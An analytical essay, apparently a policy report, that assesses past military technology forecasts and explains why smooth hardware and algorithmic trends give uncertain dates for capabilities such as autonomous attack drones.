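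For 2020 to 2040, O'Hanlon added ten technologies to the list, among them AI, quantum computing and offensive cyber operations. He predicted that military technology would probably change faster than in the previous twenty years, mostly because of computers, robotics and AI. He repeated this forecast in *Military Innovation and Technological Change* (O'Hanlon, 2022) in January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

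The war in Ukraine has confirmed much of what O'Hanlon wrote about drones. He noted that cheap drones made mass attacks affordable, and both armies now launch them in large numbers. He also warned that swarms carrying small explosives could disable parked aircraft. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia in lorries, by its own count, and attacked bombers at several air bases. The attack did the kind of damage he expected, although each drone had its own pilot and he had described a swarm that coordinated itself.

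O'Hanlon was too cautious about when robots would be able to decide whom to kill. Around 2017 General Paul Selva, then the second-highest officer in the US military, said the United States might be about a decade away from being able to build a robot that could decide when to shoot and whom to kill. In 2022 O'Hanlon thought this was still close to a decade away. If the Ukrainian supplier's account is right, drones in Ukraine were doing a crude version of this by mid-2024, and Russia had probably fielded a drone that could do so by late 2025. Selva may have had a more discerning machine in mind. But the crude version was closer than it seemed in 2022, because a free object detector and small computers able to run it were already available.

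O'Hanlon described AI mainly as software that learns to recognise things, such as missiles in photographs, and combines data from many sensors. American forces use it this way in the Maven targeting system. He did not mention language models, and adding one to Maven has reportedly made the system much faster. He also thought Russia or China might soon lead AI development. Chinese developers now make the best open-weight models, but Russia has not become a leading developer. Russia has still put AI into attack drones, often with American processors, so a country's standing in AI research was a poor guide to which army would use the technology.

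In 2022 he warned mainly of a cyberattack that would paralyse a country at the start of a war. Russia opened its invasion by disabling tens of thousands of satellite modems in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, but Ukraine kept fighting. One war is not enough to judge the forecast, which runs to 2040.

Whether drones amount to a revolution depends on the definition. The Marine Corps Association's *What Military Revolution?* argues that the changes they have brought to the battlefield in Ukraine are evolutionary. O'Hanlon's 2018 paper defines a revolutionary technology in two ways, which give different answers. In the main text, it is one that makes old weapons and tactics obsolete, which drones have not done to artillery. In a note to his ratings, it is one that performs important tasks that forces could not even attempt before, and a $500 drone that chases a moving truck seems to qualify.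 A forecaster who can choose between these definitions can claim success in either case.

### Kott and Perconti's scorecard

A larger study, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018), avoids the problem of forecasters grading themselves. Kott and Perconti collected 81 predictions about land warfare, such as "A robotic ground vehicle will be used as a scout". The predictions date from the 1990s, and most were for 2020. They came from five sources: O'Hanlon's book, a think-tank report, a magazine article, an Army study and *The War in 2020*, a novel by a US Army intelligence officer.

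Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments, at least four per statement. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, the system it described had passed its tests, was on sale or was in operational use, even experimentally, in any technologically developed country. The scientists could also give partial credit. When the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave special weight to the best-informed experts.

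The average score was 0.76 out of 1. The 38 statements about sensors, command systems, and cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. If both groups were equally easy to forecast, a gap this large would arise by chance about 0.4% of the time if half-true statements count as successes, and 3.5% if they do not. Sensing was the highest-scoring category, at 0.95, and weapons that fire at visible targets were the lowest, at 0.50.

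Some statements were too easy to get right. One was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield, and another was that multispectral sensors, which record several bands of light, would be available. American forces already had many computers in the 1991 Gulf War, and civilian satellites had carried multispectral sensors since 1972. Kott and Perconti excluded the vaguest predictions, but they also removed conditions such as "if sufficient progress is made", so their assessors sometimes scored a firmer claim than the forecaster had made.

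The standard for success was also low. The forecast that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy numerous ground targets would count as correct if a single experimental system could do it, even if no army had bought one or learned to use it. Kott and Perconti chose this standard to measure technology separately from politics and war. A planner can therefore use their score to judge whether a kind of machine was likely to exist, but not whether it would matter in battle.

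Disagreements among the forecasters explain a small part of the gap between the two groups. The nine statements about line-of-sight weapons include one that aircraft would carry powerful lasers and one that they would not, and a similar pair about electromagnetic guns. At most one statement in each pair can be entirely true. If each pair earned one point, leaving out all four statements would raise the average for physical technologies only from 0.65 to about 0.67.

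The most serious omission concerns technologies that nobody predicted. Analysts often use two measures for this kind of problem:

precision = correct predictions / all predictions

recall = correct predictions / all important developments

Kott and Perconti measured something close to precision, the share of forecasts that prove correct. A score of 0.76 on 81 statements is equivalent to about 62 correct ones. If, for example, 160 important new military technologies had appeared by 2020, the forecasters would have predicted only 39% of them. Kott and Perconti had no count of the important technologies that appeared, which they call a profound limitation because an unforeseen weapon can hurt a country as badly as a mistaken forecast.

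Both men held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory and argue that long-term forecasts can help managers decide which research to fund, so they have some interest in a high score. O'Hanlon's book also supplied 33 of the statements, more than any other source, so their study is not independent of his review.

### Predictions that computing would stop improving

Other forecasters expected too little progress. Vanweele and Tillinghast, who worked at the US Army's Picatinny Arsenal, wrote in *Overcoming the Death of Moore's Law* (2018) that the doubling of transistor density would probably end before 2025, as the parts of a chip approached the size of atoms. They based the date on magazine articles from 2016. They wanted the Army to write more efficient software and to study alternatives to silicon chips, including optical computers and machines that calculate with flowing gas or liquid.

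Around the start of 2014, James Hasik, writing for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, compared two opposed forecasts about the trend toward smaller, cheaper transistors. A contributor to The Economist expected transistors to shrink a few more times but not to get any cheaper after 2014. Consultants at McKinsey thought new manufacturing methods would extend the trend for some time.

Nvidia's chips show why it is hard to say who was right. The V100 of 2017 has 21.1 billion transistors and the B200 of 2024 has 208 billion, a doubling about every 2.1 years, which matches Moore's law almost exactly. But a B200 consists of two large pieces of silicon joined together, each with 104 billion transistors, so the number per piece doubled only about every three years. Neither count supports the claim that progress ended before 2025.

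Several other trends did slow down. Clock speeds had levelled off more than a decade before 2018, as Vanweele and Tillinghast pointed out. Energy efficiency has improved more slowly since 2000. On-chip memory cells have almost stopped shrinking, and by some industry estimates the cost of a transistor has barely fallen since about 2014, as The Economist's contributor predicted. AI chips still offer more performance per dollar each year because designers have added specialised circuits and switched to numbers with fewer bits.

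Hasik also considered what an end to cheap computing gains would mean for war. He thought warnings about armed groups with lethal robots would soon seem as silly as personal jetpacks. He overestimated how much more computing such robots needed. Nvidia's first Jetson board, which cost $192 in 2014, could perform up to about 0.3 trillion operations a second. In theory, that is enough for the small detector reportedly used in Russia's V2U drone to process almost 20 images a second, though it would process fewer in practice. The detector did not exist until 2020. The Jetson Orin chips in later Russian drones are made with a process that Samsung introduced by 2018, so an end to progress in chip manufacturing that year would not have prevented them either.

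### Were components easier to forecast than their effects?

The DARPA and O'Hanlon cases suggest that forecasters predicted advances in computing more accurately than their military effects. DARPA's planners came close on computing speed but expected the robot scout years too early. O'Hanlon foresaw better computers but not how armies would use robots or how exposed their own networks would become. Calpin's warning in 2000 also fits this pattern. Cheap electronics did undermine the Comanche helicopter, though not mainly through the countermeasures he had expected.

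Kott and Perconti found that forecasts were more accurate for information technology than for physical technology. Both groups include complete systems as well as components. An older study they cite found the same difference. Forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000 were about 80% correct for computers and communications and less than 50% correct for other fields. Its author thought the computing forecasts were easier because steady trends in cost and performance were already visible in 1967.

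Forecasters do much worse when they have to name a year. In another study that Kott and Perconti cite, a prediction counted as correct only if the error in its date was no more than 30% of the forecast interval. An event expected in twenty years had to happen between years 14 and 26. Only 14% of predictions for 11 or more years ahead passed, compared with 76% under Kott and Perconti's more lenient scoring. The two studies used different predictions, so strict timing does not explain the whole difference, but it probably explains a good part of it.

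There are exceptions in both directions. The Navy's planning system worked within about four years of the 1983 plan, and O'Hanlon's warning about parked aircraft came true within four years. But some component forecasts failed. One of the 81 statements, from O'Hanlon's book, was that networks would not be able to distribute images on the battlefield, yet cheap drones now routinely send live video to their pilots.

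Some predicted dates were too early and others too late. DARPA's date for a self-driving scout was more than a decade too early, while O'Hanlon's 2022 forecast put weapons that choose their own targets several years too late. Planners therefore cannot correct such forecasts by adding a standard delay to the date when the hardware will be ready.

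## Why a steady hardware trend does not date a military capability

The delay between a new chip and the weapon it makes possible varies, because several other things have to happen first and most of them do not follow the chip trend. The table divides the path from chip to weapon into six links.

| Link | What people can measure | What they have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware growth | Operations per joule, memory and price of modules on sale | Whether the trend continues |
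| Algorithmic efficiency | Computing needed to reach a fixed benchmark score | The rate for military tasks and small models |
| Computing the task needs | The needs of programs that already work | The needs of a program nobody has written |
| Reliability in combat | Results of tests and some battlefield hit rates | Results in new weather, jamming and disguises |
| Procurement and production | How long past programmes took, and factory output | Future budgets and political priorities |
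| The enemy's response | How fast enemies adapted before | The next countermeasure |

Hardware growth is the best known of these. Koomey, in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, reports that AMD's energy-efficiency figures for 2008 to 2016 fell almost exactly on the 2.6-year doubling trend he had found in older data. But efficiency in typical use, which includes idle time, improved faster than efficiency at full load. A drone's computer runs under heavy load for the whole flight, so the slower full-load trend is the better guide for drones.

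The amount of computing a new task needs is much less certain than the hardware trend. DARPA's 1983 plan gave figures for the computing its robot scout needed for vision, and they differed by at least a factor of ten. The same problem affects forecasts of human-level AI that start from the computing capacity of the brain. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that estimates of this capacity vary by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes to one input can move the forecast date by decades.

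### How long a gap takes to close

Suppose a task needs *R* times as much computing power as a platform can carry today. If the power it can carry doubles every *T* years, the wait follows the same formula as the life of an export limit:

t = T × log₂(R)

Closing a 100-fold gap takes 6.6 doublings, or about 10 years at the old doubling time of 1.57 years and about 17 years at the newer one of 2.6. Suppose planners think the gap is 100-fold but could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

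| Factor still needed (R) | Wait if T = 1.57 years | Wait if T = 2.6 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.2 years | 8.6 years |
| 100 | 10.4 years | 17.3 years |
| 1,000 | 15.6 years | 25.9 years |

Counting from the end of 2026, the platform could have enough computing power as early as 2032 or as late as 2052, even though both trends in the table are perfectly smooth and the forecaster has made no mistake about either.

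A tenfold error in *R* shifts the date by 3.3 × *T* years, however large the gap is. Slow trends are therefore particularly bad for dating anything. The error shifts the date by more than eight years when the doubling time is 2.6 years, but by only 20 months when it is six months.

### Better algorithms on the same chip

A 100-fold gap can also close without new hardware if developers find a way to do the task with a hundredth of the computation. An air force could then install the new program on drones it already owns. Nvidia's 2014 Jetson board was in theory fast enough to run a detector that nobody released until 2020, so for six years the missing part was software.

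Growth in data centres can also reduce the computation needed to run a model, by allowing more computation in training. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much computation in training can cut the computation for running a model roughly tenfold.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), combines hardware and software in one growth rate. It estimates that each year a dollar buys 1.5 times as much computing, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms triple what the same amount of computing can do. Multiplying these gives 11.25-fold growth a year, which the report rounds down to tenfold.

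A drone has no room for the extra chips that higher spending buys. If spending stops growing, Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed task to fall by a factor of at least four each year. Over ten years, a fourfold annual gain compounds to a factor of about a million, and a tenfold gain to a factor of 10 billion. A drone designer who assumed the tenfold rate instead of the fourfold one would overestimate the ten-year gain by a factor of almost 10,000.

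The algorithmic part is the most disputed. *The Price of Progress (2025)* found that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers, it put algorithmic progress at about threefold a year. For one test of science questions, Tadepalli reports a 90% interval of 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year, but that figure also reflects hardware and competition.

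Several other estimates are close to threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) notes that Epoch AI's estimate for training and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both imply that the computation needed halves every six to eight months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less training computation. Genewein and colleagues cite its result as higher, at about sixfold a year.

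MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives one of the higher estimates of algorithmic progress. It fits trend lines to models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level of ability with less training computation than any earlier model. The computation needed fell 16-fold a year in the median trend and 60-fold in a weighted average. The paper forecasts a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

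The lowest estimate comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed improvements from small language models and measured how much more computation the models then needed. An earlier study had estimated that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5-fold a year. At small scales, Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold, or at most 1.5-fold a year. Most of the remaining gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which has a larger advantage when more computation is used for training. Tadepalli calculates that the improvements that help equally at every scale add only about 9% a year.

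The next table shows how long a 100-fold gap would last under each estimate. It assumes that the hardware's efficiency doubles every 2.6 years (1.3-fold growth a year) and that the algorithmic gain applies fully to the drone.

| Source of the algorithmic estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | Years to close a 100-fold gap |
|---|---|---|
| None (hardware only) | 1 | 17.3 |
| Tadepalli, gains at every scale | 1.09 | 13 |
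| *The Price of Progress* | 3 | 3.4 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6 | 2.2 |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 1.5 |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 1.1 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A model that takes a third of the computation to train may still need as much memory and time to run on a drone, so *The Price of Progress*, which looks at the cost of running models, is closer to what a drone designer needs. The rate of improvement also depends on the type of model. A detector that an army trains on a single chip will probably improve at roughly the slow, small-scale rate, while a compact language model from a company with a large data centre can benefit from the faster rate.

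Multiplying separate gains can also give too high a total. When Gundlach and colleagues combined several improvements, they got a 7.9-fold gain, although multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7-fold.

The growth rate may not stay constant either. Tadepalli models what happens when AI does more and more AI research, with no growth in chips or human staff. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. Uncertainty about algorithmic efficiency accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. If progress accelerates, *T* will shrink over time and the waiting-time formula will give dates that are too late.

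### How smooth progress produces a jump

A drone can run a model only if the model fits in its memory. Suppose a drone's module has 7 gigabytes free and the model an army wants takes 15. If developers can halve the model's size every three months, it will fit after about 3.3 months. Until then, the drone gains nothing from the reductions in size. Once the model fits, every drone with that module can run it after a software update, and an observer who counts chips or drones will see no change. GovAI's forecast of one to three years is for a threshold of this kind.

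Missions made up of many steps produce a similar effect. If a drone has to get 20 steps right in a row and succeeds at each one 90% of the time, it completes 12% of its missions. At 95% per step it completes 36%, and at 99% it completes 82%. A steady fall in the error rate for each step, from 10% to 1%, would therefore turn a drone that usually fails into one that usually works.

### Why the last errors cost the most

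Progress can also seem to stall just before a system is good enough. AI models often improve according to a power law, in which each doubling of computing removes the same fraction of the remaining errors. Suppose the error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the computing used. Cutting it from 10% to 1% takes 100 times as much computing, and cutting it to 0.1% takes another 100 times as much. If a developer trains a new model for each step, training the last one takes about 99% of the total computing.

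Software tests give a rough idea of how long this might take. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a finding that AI systems could complete about 80% of well-defined software tasks that take human experts 30 minutes, and that the length of such tasks was doubling every seven months. Tadepalli mentions a simple statistical model in which an AI system is equally likely to fail in each minute of human work. Under that model, raising the success rate on a 30-minute task from 50% to 80% would take less than a year, but raising it from 80% to 99.9% would require a 223-fold cut in the per-minute failure rate, which takes 7.8 doublings, or about four and a half years. The newest models can handle longer tasks, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

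METR, the nonprofit that runs these tests, has measured faster progress since 2023, with a doubling every 131 days. At that rate, the wait for 99.9% falls to 2.8 years. But METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, and METR says they differ systematically from real work. They also have no enemy trying to make the software fail. The calculation therefore shows how much longer it can take to eliminate the last errors, but it can't predict when a weapon will be reliable.

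Armies also choose how much reliability they require, so two armies with the same chip and model could field the same weapon years apart. CSIS reports that Russia has kept developing its use of the V2U drone despite civilian casualties. American drone autonomy still needs significant pilot involvement. Steckler (2026) expects trust to determine how widely US forces use AI, and warns that cutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could therefore slow adoption.

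### Budgets, factories and an enemy who adapts

Better chips do little to shorten the time that budgets, contracts and factories take. If a major American programme takes 12 years to reach its first usable capability, it makes little difference whether the computing gap closes in one year or three. For a cheap drone that needs only a software update, that two-year difference could determine which side has the capability first.

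Civilian technologies differ widely in how quickly they spread and produce results. Sarma and colleagues cite research that factories in the United States took two to four decades to become more productive after they began to adopt electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Factory owners had to rebuild their plants, while ChatGPT's users already had the computers they needed. A new aircraft also requires new construction, whereas a new AI model for an existing drone can use hardware that is already in place.

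The enemy can also make the task harder while developers are still working on it. If the available computing grows by a factor *G* each year and the computing the task needs grows by a factor *g*, the wait becomes

t = log(R) / (log(G) − log(g))

If available computing grows fourfold each year and the task stays the same, a 100-fold gap closes in 3.3 years. If new decoys and jammers double the computing needed each year, the gap takes 6.6 years to close. If they quadruple it, the gap never closes. These values of *g* are only examples, because nobody has measured how fast countermeasures raise the computing a weapon needs.

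Genewein and colleagues argue that cheaper AI encourages both cyber attackers and defenders to use much more of it, so the cost of staying competitive may not fall even though each operation gets cheaper.

An enemy can also take a capability away after it arrives, as Russia did by jamming the Excalibur shell. A forecast that gives only an arrival date leaves out how long the weapon will remain useful.

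### Forecasts that change what they predict

Moore's law became more accurate because people believed it. Chip companies based their shared technology plans on it, and each feared falling behind if it missed the expected pace. Sarma and colleagues note that Gordon Moore called the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The trend is therefore smooth partly because companies planned around it, and it could end if they decided that the next step was not worth the cost.

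Military forecasts can change budgets, controls and countermeasures. A warning that a rival will soon have self-steering drones may persuade a government to buy defences, which would make the drones less effective, or to restrict chip exports, which would delay them. The same warning can also lead the government to speed up its own drone programme.

GovAI recommends changes that could affect its own forecast. It wants AI companies to consider giving vetted defence firms access to coding tools with fewer restrictions, and it wants the Pentagon to collect and share data for training drone models. If the companies and the Pentagon follow this advice, American drones may become capable sooner than the trend suggests. The forecast would then be hard to score, even if it was a good one.

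AI companies often do not publish the techniques that make their models more efficient, which makes progress harder to track. Researchers therefore rely heavily on open models, which may improve at a different rate. Anthropic has sorted its research work into 378 categories and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only overall shares, so Tadepalli could not use the category ratings.

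Public test scores can mislead too. Sarma and colleagues report that the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one people could download. Armed forces have stronger reasons than companies to hide failures and to keep successful techniques from the enemy.

### What trend-based forecasts do well

The hardware trend can still be useful. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested such trends on 53 technologies. They modeled each year's change in cost as an average step plus a random one, made forecasts using only the data available at various past dates, and compared those forecasts with what happened next. The errors matched the distribution their model predicted, so a forecaster can state in advance how wrong a trend is likely to be.

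In the simplest version of the model, the typical error of a forecast *τ* years ahead, on a logarithmic scale, is

error ≈ K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where *K* is the size of the random yearly change and *m* the number of past years used to estimate the trend. Suppose *K* is 0.2, or about 20% a year, and the forecaster has 20 years of data. A ten-year forecast will then typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.2. With a doubling time of 2.6 years, this moves the date by about three years, compared with more than eight for a tenfold error in *R*. In this example, better chip data would help much less than a better estimate of what the task requires.

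The main alternative to forecasting from a trend over time is Wright's law, under which costs fall with the total number of units ever made. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two methods and found that their errors were usually similar in size and in the same direction. If both methods give a planner the same forecast, their agreement is therefore weaker evidence for it than it might seem.

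Sarma and colleagues rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal and specific dates for human-level AI as a weak one. Planners should follow the trend when their question is only about hardware. Doing so also keeps them from wrongly assuming that an enemy's computers will stay as they are.

### Planning without a single date

The simplest alternative is to forecast a range for the growth rate, which can be useful even if it is very wide. MIRI's interval for algorithmic progress runs from twofold to 200-fold a year. If either rate continued and hardware improved 1.3-fold a year, a 100-fold gap would close in between ten months and five years. An air force whose next aircraft will take 12 years to develop can conclude that it should leave room for the capability, even without knowing the date.

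Farmer and Lafond's tests are good evidence that forecast ranges work for hardware costs, but the evidence for AI milestones is much weaker. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, have a good record on questions with clear answers, but that record may not extend to distant or vague ones. Sarma and colleagues cite a study of 95 predictions about when human-level AI would arrive, in which experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

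A forecast can depend as much on the wording of the question as on the evidence. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, a date that had been 2060 a year earlier. When the survey asked about the full automation of all jobs, the date was 2116. A military forecast therefore needs a question exact enough that it can have a single answer, such as "When will a drone under 25 kilograms hit half of its targets without a radio link?", rather than "When will drones be autonomous?", which has several reasonable answers.

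Planners who use scenarios do not need to agree on when a capability will arrive. Sarma and colleagues compare AI planning with planning for a war over Taiwan, which defence officials prepare for without first settling how likely it is. Planners could test a new aircraft against one future in which onboard AI arrives in two years and another in which it takes fifteen. There is little evidence on whether such exercises improve decisions, although they can influence advice. In exercises held in 2024, participants' policy advice varied greatly with how they defined human-level AI and how much time they thought they had.

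Early indicators are more useful when they relate closely to the weapon. A defence ministry could track the best model that runs in 8 gigabytes of memory, how long it takes to respond, and how often drones hit their targets under jamming. Ukrainian investigators found a good indicator when V2U drones began to arrive without modems, which was stronger evidence of the drones' independence than any chip trend could be.

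Benchmarks make poorer indicators, because leading ones often stop distinguishing between models within two years of release. Sarma and colleagues also advise against automatic "trip wires", thresholds that would commit a government to a particular response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached other striking milestones without dramatic changes in policy. Officials may disagree about what a milestone means, and the right response may depend on facts nobody could have known when they set the threshold.

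A review date lets regulators update a rule's numbers as they become outdated. A rule that can tolerate fourfold growth in computing power needs a review about every five years if the relevant doubling time is 2.6 years, but every year if algorithms and hardware together improve fourfold a year.

Such reviews have a mixed record. Repeated increases in the MTOPS export limits kept them from covering ordinary office computers, but the Pentagon seems to have missed its September 2026 deadline for updating its directive on autonomous weapons. Lawmakers could make a rule expire unless officials renew it, which would give officials a stronger reason to meet the deadline. But if officials still missed it, there might be no rule until they agreed on a new one.
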